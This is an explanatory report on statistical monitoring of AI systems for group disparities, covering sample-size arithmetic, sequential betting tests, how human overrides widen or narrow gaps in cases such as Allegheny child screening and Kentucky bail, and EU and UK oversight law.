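Teams will be tempted to misreport the third result as a pass. *KAISEN* notes that a clean audit can mean that there is no disparity, that the disparity lies outside what was audited, or that the group was too small. The printed result looks the same in every case. In an experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a 15-point gap in about 95% of runs when the group had 120 members, but in only 9% when it had five. The paper recommends calling such small groups unresolved and looking for other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how they relate to group membership.

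Statistics cannot supply the tolerance itself. That depends on how much harm an error does and whether anyone corrects it.

### How many people a monitor needs

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates:

***n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

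| Gap to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---:|
| False-positive rates of 1.3% and 3.3% | 880 healthy people |
| False-positive rates of 1.5% and 2.0% | 10,800 healthy people |
| Sensitivities of 80% and 70% | 290 people with the disease |

The requirement in the last row is the hardest to meet, although it looks easy. If 0.6% of people have the disease, the programme must screen about 48,000 people in each group to include 290 who have it. For a group that makes up a tenth of a programme with 100,000 screens a year, that would take almost five years, and the team would then have to wait for the missed cases to come to light.

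In the North East London comparison of eye-screening systems, this problem arose with proliferative retinopathy, which is rare. *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team chose a sample intended to keep the lower ends of the confidence intervals for sensitivity in White, Black and South Asian patients within one percentage point of each other.

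With 100,000 visits, the team expected 200 to 300 cases in each of the White and South Asian groups but 100 to 150 in the Black group, and the lower ends could have differed by up to five points. With 200,000 visits, it expected about 600 cases in each of the first two groups and 300 in the Black group, which met the standard. For example, if a system found 95% of cases in every group, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 93% in a group with 600 cases, 92% in one with 300 and 89% in one with 100.

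This standard makes the estimates similarly precise, but it does not require the systems to perform equally well. Meeting it took two years of visits at a centre that screens over 100,000 people a year, so a monitor held to the same standard could report on proliferative disease only once every two years.

### Why small groups wait longer for protection

Suppose a team checks each group's false-positive rate every month and raises an alarm when the rate is more than three standard deviations above the normal 1.5%. The true rate then rises to 2.0%.

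In a group with 5,000 healthy people a month, the alarm sounds at 101 false positives. The team can expect 100, so the chance of an alarm in any month is about even. In a group with 500, random variation affects the rate more, so the alarm is set at a higher rate. It sounds at 16 false positives, while the team can expect only ten, so the chance of an alarm in any month is about one in twenty. The average wait for an alarm is about two months for the larger group and 21 months for the smaller.

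In both groups, about 50 extra people receive a false alarm before the monitor detects the change. The total harm is similar, but everyone in the smaller group faces the higher risk for ten times as long.

A team can shorten this wait by combining data from several months. Ten months of data would include 5,000 people from the smaller group and give an even chance of detection. But the team would see a result only every ten months, and if a fault began in the tenth month, the nine normal months would dilute its effect on the result.

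Ten hospitals that pool their figures reach 5,000 in one month. Pooling works well if all of them have the same problem, such as a bad software update. If only one has a faulty camera, its rise from 1.5% to 2.0% moves the pooled rate to just 1.55%.

Statistical borrowing makes a small group's estimates less erratic by moving them towards a value the team expects, often the overall average. Suppose the system wrongly flags 16 of the 500 healthy people in a group, or 3.2%. If the team adds 500 imaginary people with the overall rate of 1.5%, the estimate falls to 2.35%. This prevents many false alarms, but it assumes that the small group resembles everyone else, which is what the monitor is supposed to check. Borrowing is less risky for ranking which groups to investigate than for declaring a group safe.

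Enriched samples are most useful for measuring missed disease. Several hospitals could collect 300 scans from patients in the small group with known cancer and run every new version of the AI on them. This would let them estimate sensitivity in a day instead of after several years. But gathering the scans takes work, and testing on old scans cannot detect a problem with this month's patients or equipment.

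The remaining option is to keep human review for the small group, as NHS England wants when DERM assesses patients with black or brown skin. This takes staff time and does not by itself provide the missing evidence.

### Repeated tests and many groups

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable if the team runs it once. If the team runs it on new data every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even when nothing is wrong. If it tests ten groups every month, it runs 120 tests a year and can expect six false alarms. After investigating that many false alarms, staff will be slower to investigate the next alarm.

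The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of the 120 has a false-alarm rate of about 0.04%. The team then needs about 2.4 times as many people to detect the same gap, so detecting gaps in small groups takes even longer. Fajtl and colleagues planned to treat a difference as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 10,000 times. Davis and colleagues used a threshold of one in 100 and made no further correction, because their study was exploratory. KAISEN uses a less strict method that limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms. This suits a yearly search for leads, since a team can investigate some false ones.

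Confidence intervals on a live chart have a similar problem. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes error bounds that hold at a single moment from wider ones that hold at all moments simultaneously. A team that watches a chart all year and acts when the gap looks large needs the wider bounds.

### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that a team can check as often as it likes. An imaginary gambler bets that the system treats two groups differently, and if she wins a lot of money, that is evidence that it does.

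To compare false-positive rates in groups A and B, the test works like this:

1. The gambler starts with £1.
2. She chooses a stake *λ* between −½ and ½, using only past results. A positive stake is a bet that group B has more false alarms, and a negative stake is a bet on group A.
3. The team looks at the next healthy person from each group. *A* is 1 if the system wrongly flagged the person from group A and 0 if it did not, and *B* works the same way.
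4. The team multiplies her money by 1 + *λ*(*B* − *A*).
5. If she has £20 or more, the alarm sounds. Otherwise she bets again.

With a stake of 0.4, her money grows by 40% when only the person from group B gets a false alarm and shrinks by 40% when only the person from group A does. It stays the same if the system flagged both or neither. When the two groups have the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely, so no strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is then at most one in 20. This limit covers all the checks together, so the team can look every day. By contrast, a cumulative-sum chart will eventually signal a disparity even when there is none.

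If the true rates are 1.3% and 3.3%, a gambler who always stakes 0.4 needs about 660 pairs of people to reach £20. A small group with about 830 healthy people a month would provide that many pairs in less than a month. If the rates are 1.5% and 2.0%, she loses money over time with the same stake. The best stake is about 0.15, and she needs about 8,200 pairs, or ten months. Since nobody knows the gap beforehand, Chugg and colleagues start the stake at zero and adjust it after each result, which makes the test somewhat slower than in these examples.

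A monitoring team can adapt the method to most of the problems it meets. If no new person has arrived from one group, the gambler waits until someone does, then bets using the average of those who have arrived from the other group. To allow a tolerance of, say, one percentage point, the team subtracts 0.01 from *B* − *A*. To detect a gap in the other direction as well, it runs a second game and raises the alarm level in both to £40. With four groups and no tolerance, it runs three games, each comparing one group with the next, and sets the alarm level at £60.

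On credit, census and insurance data, the betting test usually detected unfairness sooner than ordinary tests with the same rate of false alarms. It can miss a short-lived gap.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) adds a way to stop when a system seems fair. After each case, the test compares whether the data better fit a gap above the tolerance or one below it. It stops when one explanation is clearly better. If the cases run out first, the result is "inconclusive". The paper applies the test to models that predict whether someone earns over $50,000, with a tolerance of five percentage points between men and women.

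When the share of people predicted to earn that much differed by 17 points, the test found a violation after about 190 cases on average. At nine points it needed about 2,350, and a quarter of the runs were inconclusive. The hardest case was a 7.5-point difference in sensitivity, where 80% of the runs were inconclusive. An ordinary test that used all 3,362 available high earners gave the right answer every time. Stopping early saves a lot of work when a gap is large, but a team with a gap near its tolerance will probably need all its data. Unlike the betting test, the test by Pitsiorlas and colleagues does not guarantee a false-alarm rate.

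A team that prefers a cumulative-sum chart should set the alarm threshold using data from its own patients. In KAISEN's simulations, which used only synthetic patients, the same threshold gave false alarms in some populations and missed real changes in others.

### Unequal follow-up

No statistical test can correct for data that are more complete for one group than for the other. Suppose again that the true false-positive rates are 1.3% and 3.3%. Within three months, 90% of the wrongly flagged people in the larger group have had the follow-up test that clears them, but only 50% in the smaller group have, perhaps because they live further from the clinic. If the team counts only confirmed false alarms, it gets rates of about 1.2% and 1.7%, and the measured gap is only about a quarter of the true gap.

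If one group is less likely to return at all, the team can give more weight to the people it does follow up, since waiting equally long for both groups does not solve the problem. In the smaller group, each confirmed false alarm would count as two, because half of the false alarms are missing. The betting test can use weights like these when a programme samples some people more often than others.

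Weighting works only if the people who returned resemble those who did not, which is doubtful when people stay away because they feel well or cannot get time off work. To check, the hospital could try to reach a random sample of the missing people through home visits or evening appointments. It should also publish the share of people followed up in each group, so that readers can tell when a small gap might be due to missing results.

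### Who acts on an alarm

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists unanswered questions for researchers and policymakers, including whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool. A hospital cannot wait for a general answer, so it should name one person who can restore human review or suspend the system for the affected group, and give that person a deadline for deciding. The same person should handle unresolved results, or a small group's results can remain unresolved for years without anyone deciding whether that is acceptable.

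Updating the model does not reliably close a gap between groups. Davis and colleagues tested a method that recalibrated their models whenever predictions became less accurate for patients as a whole. For pneumonia, the updates helped both Black and White patients but left the gap between them. For readmission, they brought the accuracy gap between men and women back to near its original size. In some other comparisons, men benefited more than women. The team therefore has to measure each group again after every update, including updates made for other reasons.

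### Tools that flag single cases

Software can now run some of these comparisons live. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that plots the rates for each group and warns when the gap passes a limit. The paper applies it to the Google Play Store's content moderation in December 2025. Automated systems handled over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month, but the share for German often fell below 80% and rose to nearly 100% at weekends. These figures show how the store made its decisions, but not which language had more errors.

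Even a live display of disparities can be delayed by the wait for outcomes. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed old data from the COMPAS risk score, and its chart had to leave out the first two years because a false positive can be confirmed only after a defendant has gone two years without reoffending.

Other tools look for unfairness to individuals by testing whether the system treats similar people alike, which requires no data on outcomes. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, Clemont, which stores every past case and searches them whenever the system makes a new decision. If it finds a similar person who got a different decision, it raises an alarm and shows both cases to a human expert. The search takes at most a few seconds, even with very large models. The expert can still change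 the new decision if it has not taken effect, but the earlier person may have received theirs months ago.

A monitor that compares applicants only with earlier ones can miss unfair treatment when no earlier applicant was similar. *Taming the AI Monster*, by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, describes a tool that generates similar applicants. It makes small changes to an applicant's details, runs each variant through the AI and looks for the one whose score gap with the real applicant most exceeds what their similarity would justify.

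They illustrate this with an imaginary university that scores 4,096 applicants for a PhD. The tool flags three. One is Alexa, whose score is low enough for rejection. An invented applicant who differs from her only in having attended the university ranked just below hers scores well above the cut-off. The employee who oversees admissions finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, while most at the other are not. She has found an unfair score and a possible case of racial discrimination for the university to investigate. She also finds that the tool scored another applicant, John, too generously, and she rejects him.

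Someone has to decide what counts as "similar" before either tool can work, and this is as much a moral choice as setting a tolerance. Any system with a cut-off will treat two nearly identical people differently if they fall on either side of it, so an alarm is a reason to look at a case rather than proof of unfairness. The absence of an alarm proves even less, because the invented-person search may run out of time before it finds a counterexample. Baum and colleagues warn against telling overseers that a score is fair just because the tool found nothing.

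Neither tool can replace comparing groups. A system could treat every pair of similar people alike and still miss far more disease in one group, for example because its cameras take poorer pictures of that group's eyes.

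## How human overrides change disparities

Comparing groups by the AI's output alone can mislead, because reviewers may change that output before the final decision, which is what affects people. Their changes may make decisions unequal even when the AI treats two groups alike, or may correct a biased AI so that it does little harm. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends examining predictions, final decisions and outcomes together. It mentions a trial in which caseworkers largely ignored an algorithm's suggestions for helping job seekers. Few job seekers can have benefited from those suggestions, however fair they were, because caseworkers rarely acted on them.

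### Three figures for each group

For each group, a monitoring team needs to know how often the AI refers people, how often reviewers override it in each direction, and how many referrals remain at the end. In this invented example, there are 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Referrals by the AI | 100 | 100 |
| Referrals that reviewers cancel | 20 | 40 |
| Referrals that reviewers add | 9 | 9 |
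| Final referrals | 89 | 69 |

A team that checked only the AI would find equal referral rates of 10%. The final rates are 8.9% and 6.9%. In general, if the AI refers a share *r* of a group, and reviewers cancel a share *c* of those referrals and add a share *a* of the people the AI did not refer, then

**final referral rate = *r*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *r*)*a***

The team should record cancelled referrals (*c*) and added referrals (*a*) separately, because two groups with the same number of overrides can end up with different numbers of referrals. Suppose the AI refers 100 people in each group. If reviewers cancel 20 referrals and add 40 in group A, but cancel 40 and add 20 in group B, they override the AI 60 times in each group, yet group A ends up with 120 referrals and group B with 80.

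Unequal override rates can be fair. If the AI refers 100 people in each group and is right about 80 in group A but only 60 in group B, a perfect reviewer would cancel 20 referrals in group A and 40 in group B. If the AI is right about 80 in both groups, cancelling 40 in group B would take a referral away from at least 20 people who needed it. The team therefore has to find out which overrides were right, as well as how many there were.

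In the North East London comparison of eye-screening systems, EyeArt flagged 48.1% of Black patients and 35.8% of White patients among those without referable disease. If graders cleared 90% of these false alarms in both groups, 4.8% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the White patients would still get an unnecessary referral, and the gap would shrink from 12.3 percentage points to 1.2. But if graders cleared 95% of the false alarms for White patients and 90% for Black patients, the gap would be 3.0 points. Black patients without referable disease would then be 2.7 times as likely as White patients to get an unnecessary referral, though they were 1.3 times as likely to be flagged by the AI.

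Large differences in cancellation rates between groups take fewer referrals to detect than small ones. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, a team needs about 80 AI referrals in each group to tell a 20% cancellation rate from a 40% one, and about 1,100 to tell 20% from 25%.

### Hiring and lending with a fair or a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The professionals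 knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from an AI that used all six characteristics and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the first AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

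The warning seems to have made no difference. Even when the AI most strongly favored one applicant, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the two AIs equally often and afterwards rated them equally fair.

Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time (plausibly from just over 50% to about 58%). Germans chose an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, while Italians had almost no preference.

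The discriminatory AI moved choices towards men and Germans. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul and colleagues, reports that this AI turned the preference for women into a preference for men. The summary of the longer report gives the same result, but the report's detailed analysis shows the reversal mainly among male professionals. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still chose against Italians.

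The fair AI's effect on gender is surprisingly large. If people follow an AI only slightly more often than chance, removing gender from its grades should remove only a little of their own preference. Perhaps seeing the AI rate gender "irrelevant" made people less inclined to consider it. Some of the effect may also be luck, since the preference was small to begin with.

The experiment also shows how two biases can offset each other. People who tended to favour women received advice that favoured men, so their final choices could look more balanced than either their own preferences or the advice. A team that checked only the final totals might find no gender gap, even though some applicants had lost out because of their gender.

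The professionals had little chance to do well, because they had only the same six characteristics as the AI to correct it with and never learned whether their choices were good. Their choices were no better than random ones. Bankers with the discriminatory AI got back an average of 110 units for every 100 they lent, and would have got 120 if they had followed its advice. The 120 figure probably overstates the AI's performance, because the researchers had trained it on the same 528 applicants.

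The experiment's stakes were also only a few euros, and participants never met the applicants. The 13 professionals who were interviewed generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. Discrimination in a real workplace could therefore be higher or lower than in the experiment, depending on what the employer wants.

### Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

Green cites the hotline screeners in Allegheny County as an example of people overriding an algorithm's errors. These screeners, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county will investigate, had more information. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20 based on the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or more, a screener needs a supervisor's approval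 to decline an investigation.

A software fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores, often because it read parts of a family's history as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study how screeners responded to wrong scores. When the displayed score meant that screeners needed approval to decline a case, they sent 66% of cases for investigation. The figure was 57% for cases that the fault had wrongly put in this category, so screeners resisted some of the inflated scores but accepted more than half.

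The screeners were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had good reasons for their choices.

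Although people caught these errors, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the county introduced the tool. The investigation rate fell only slightly for Black children and rose only slightly for White children.

Cheng and colleagues instead asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. The county later sent them better data, and the same researchers published corrected results in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. They simulated a policy of investigating every child whom the tool rated high-risk:

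| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The workers' gap was less than half the tool's. The workers also investigated fewer children than the tool would have, but this explains only a small part of the difference. If they had reduced both rates in the same proportion, they would have investigated about 58.5% of Black children instead of 50.2%. The result also depends on how strictly the simulated policy uses the tool. If the county had investigated only children in the tool's "mandatory" category, the gap would have been 11.7 points, still larger than the workers'.

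However, the gap was already 7.8 points before the tool was introduced. The workers kept the tool from adding a large disparity, but the existing one hardly changed.

It is unclear whether this reduced accuracy. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original analysis, but two points less accurate with the corrected data. Both analyses counted a decision as accurate if it matched the outcomes the tool was built to predict. Workers had other aims too, so Stapleton and colleagues compare this to judging a player at "a game they are not actually playing". A smaller gap in referral rates is an improvement only if it does not leave more children in danger.

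### A trial in which the AI narrowed the workers' gap

In another American county, the disparity came from the workers. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial with 4,681 children in which child-protection teams could consult a risk score for randomly chosen families but were free to ignore it.

Among children with below-median risk, teams without the score investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than the rate for other children. Teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

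The score does not seem to have made children less safe overall. Children whose teams could consult it had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, although chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 15. The evidence was slightly stronger for an index that combined several signs of harm. The trial was too small to rule out an increase in harm for low-risk Black children.

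Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide alone, for legal and practical reasons. They estimate from the trial data that its decisions would have been worse than those of the teams with the score, and would have led to disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income children. They think the score spared workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. Equity also improved more in larger teams, perhaps because more people could question a doubtful decision.

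### Bail in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky widened a disparity by overriding a recommendation. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must pay money bail to leave jail before trial. The judge usually decides in a few minutes, during a phone call with a court officer. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how judges already received a risk level of low, moderate or high when a June 2011 law added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up 90% of cases. Shortly before the law, only 32% of these defendants avoided money bail.

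Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the law increased decisions without money bail by about 50% for these defendants. In slides on the same research, Albright reports that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with identical scores. The recommendation was the same for both, so the difference came from the overrides.

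De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a 2019 paper by Albright, which found that the racial gap in detention grew after the reform. The gap grew partly because judges overrode low and moderate risk levels more often for Black defendants, and partly because judges in counties with more White residents followed the recommendations more often.

The second reason can create a gap even if no judge treats two defendants differently because of race. Suppose one county has 900 White and 100 Black defendants, and its judges release 60% of each group without money bail. Another has 500 of each, and its judges release 40% of each group. Overall, judges release 53% of White defendants and 43% of Black defendants. This gap would close if the second county's judges followed the recommendation as often as the first county's, but retraining judges about race would not close it. A team that finds a gap in final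 decisions should therefore break down overrides by reviewer and by site before concluding that individual reviewers are biased.

Override rates can also change over time. The Intercept (2020) reports that the reform's effect quickly wore off as Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits, with more than half of the initial effect gone by the start of 2016. A single check soon after the reform could have missed this decline.

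### Why overrides narrow some gaps and widen others

Part of the answer is simple arithmetic. Suppose reviewers follow the AI in a share *w* of cases, and otherwise decide as they would have done alone. If *w* is the same for both groups, then

**final gap = *w* × AI's gap + (1 − *w*) × reviewers' own gap**

Adding human reviewers will narrow a disparity if the reviewers' own disparity is smaller than the AI's, and widen it if theirs is larger. In Allegheny County, the tool's disparity was larger than the workers'. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the workers had the larger disparity among low-risk children, so the tool's score could help reduce it. A fairer AI has less effect when reviewers rarely follow it. If they follow it in only one case in ten, nine tenths of their own disparity will remain.

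Reviewers do not follow an AI at random, though. If they follow it more often for one group, the final gap between groups can be larger than both the gap in the AI's recommendations and the gap in the reviewers' own decisions. For example, Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for some defendants. Suppose judges alone would have released 32% of these defendants in each racial group on those terms. If the judges follow the recommendation for 30% of White defendants and 20% of Black defendants, and decide the remaining cases as before, they will release 52% of White defendants and 46% of Black defendants. The final decisions would have a gap even though neither the recommendation nor the judges' earlier decisions had one.

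Whether overrides help seems to depend most on whether people have information that the AI lacks. Allegheny's screeners heard the call and could look up the correct family records, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no information beyond what the AI had. Grimon and Mills also cite the study of the American health-cost algorithm as evidence that experts can partly correct an algorithm's bias when they know more about the case.

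People who override an algorithm often make poor use of information it lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used the extra information better. An average across all the judges would have hidden this difference.

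Experience alone does not explain the difference. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 44% of the professionals had more than five years' experience in their field, but their experience was not in predicting who would be good at arithmetic. Allegheny's screeners had done the same task before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would be as good at noticing a wrong score. If not, reviewers' overrides could get worse as experienced staff leave, even if the AI stays the same.

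Incentives can push overrides in one direction. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Albright argues that Kentucky's recommendation worked by letting judges share the blame for a release that went wrong. The share of decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points even for people with minor charges and no risk factors, for whom the risk level could not have given the judge any new information.

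In cancer screening, false alarms are discovered long before wrongly cancelled referrals are. A reviewer who hears only about her false alarms may learn to cancel too many referrals. If one group has more false alarms, she may become especially quick to cancel that group's referrals, including the correct ones.

A hospital can look for this by measuring the gap between patient groups in its reviewers' own decisions, either before it installs the AI or by having them read a sample of cases without it. It can then ask a second clinician to recheck a sample of cancelled referrals from each group, without telling her the patient's group or the first reviewer's decision. She should also recheck some referrals that the reviewers upheld, so that she cannot assume every case she sees was cancelled.

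## What regulators require of reviewers and of monitors

The law covers both forms of oversight. Some rules give people a right to have a human consider their case, while others require manufacturers or hospitals to monitor how a system performs. Most laws don't require a hospital to recheck the referrals its reviewers cancelled.

| Law | Form of oversight | Who has the duty | Position in December 2026 |
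|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Active | The organisation that decides | In force |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | Active | The organisation that decides | In force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Open to both readings | Providers and deployers | Apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for most medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Passive | Providers | Little practical effect before those dates |
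| EU Medical Device Regulation | Passive | Mainly manufacturers | In force |
| US medical-device reporting rules | Passive | Manufacturers and hospitals | In force |
| US rule on patient care decision support tools | Passive | Healthcare organisations with federal funding | Issued in 2024, with full compliance due by May 2025 |

In the AI Act, a *provider* develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a *deployer*, such as a hospital, uses it.

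### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a loan typically does. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

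Under European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR merely by having an employee approve every output. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay and whose scores lenders used. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, as Baum and Laux note. This applies when the lender "draws strongly" on the score, so a bank employee's signature on the refusal doesn't settle whether a human decided.

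A lender that nearly always follows the score may have careless employees or a very accurate score, so it is hard to say how much reliance is too much. Planted errors would help distinguish the two cases. The EDPS suggests that an organisation should presume a system is deciding alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. This is advice on good practice, and the briefing offers no legal interpretation.

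The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations have more freedom to automate significant decisions, provided they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, and may apply when DERM discharges a patient without a second read.

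In its guidance, the UK's data protection regulator expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation against other information and to have the authority and competence to reject it. Neither the Act nor this guidance sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

### Two readings of Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, supports both monitoring whole systems and reviewing single cases. Overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies and stop it, and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation.

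In *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, Shojaei and colleagues point out that a hospital could read Article 14 as a duty to verify outputs, such as a lesion the AI has marked, or as a duty to make sure the system works properly, for example by reviewing its logs. The passage from the Act's preamble on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73* page favours the second reading, since it refers to people overseeing how systems function and addressing the systems' impacts over their whole lifecycle.

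Article 14 is better read as requiring that people be able to override any output, but not that they inspect every one. Where legislators wanted people to check each result, they wrote a separate rule. Before acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, a deployer must have at least two competent people verify it separately. This rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule would be largely unnecessary if Article 14 already required a person to check every output of every high-risk system. But passive oversight alone would not be enough, because a team that only read quarterly figures could not override an output in time.

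Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires more than a sign-off. They say an overseer must be prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and must be able to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who approves every output without thinking takes part in each decision, which may satisfy the wording of Article 22, but does not oversee the system effectively.

This contrast is weaker in practice, because data protection authorities already expect more than token human involvement under Article 22. Baum and Laux also say they are not trying to explain the AI Act's terms, but their conclusion fits the word "effectively" and the evidence that people often approve wrong outputs.

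The European Commission's *Article 26* likewise requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, but a hospital that gave reviewers too little time would find it hard to claim that it supported them.

### The delay to the AI Act

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. These products include most AI-enabled medical devices, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. Guides that give August 2026 as the deadline for hospitals are out of date.

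The regulation's preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union, cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments as the causes. Companies that follow an approved standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

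Hospitals may need the extra time. In an EU study cited in *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

The duties could also change before they apply. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements for those products. The requirements it may limit include Article 14 but not Article 26. However, Shojaei and colleagues find no specific human oversight duty in the Medical Device Regulation, so it would be hard to show that device law gives protection equal to Article 14's. A separate European Commission proposal (2025) would amend device law and move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's list of product laws where Articles 14, 26 and 72 do not directly apply.

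### Monitoring after release

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. The EU did not formally postpone this article, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply yet. The article does not specify error limits, sample sizes or groups to compare. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Manufacturers may build the duties into the monitoring they already do under device law.

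Device law is the main source of monitoring duties for medical AI today. Manufacturers must gather data on their products in use, investigate serious incidents and correct the causes. They have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 if a patient dies or has an unexpected and serious decline in health, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. They must also report significant rises in less serious problems, which the AI Act does not require.

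Teams that monitor disparities also need data on ethnicity or health, which the GDPR restricts. Article 4a of the AI Act, added in 2026, lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must not give anyone else access to the data, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Both restrictions complicate long-term monitoring. Hospitals that rely on Article 4a could not pool patients' records to study small groups, though they might be able to pool counts. A team that deleted its data after one correction would need new data to check the next software update.

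### One prostate scan system under both duties

Shojaei and colleagues apply the AI Act and medical device law to a system that looks for serious prostate cancer on MRI scans. They chose a representative design and collected no data from hospitals, so the case shows what the law would require rather than how well the arrangement works.

If the system is confident that a scan shows no serious cancer, its answer becomes the final diagnosis. It sends uncertain negatives and likely cancers to a radiologist, who can override it before the patient gets a result. Staff must also be able to override a confident negative, for example by sending a blurred scan to a radiologist. But somebody has to notice a problem first, and no radiologist routinely looks at the confident negatives. The operator of the MRI machine may spot a blurred image, and a urologist may doubt the result because of a patient's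 other tests, but both could miss a faint tumour on a clear image.

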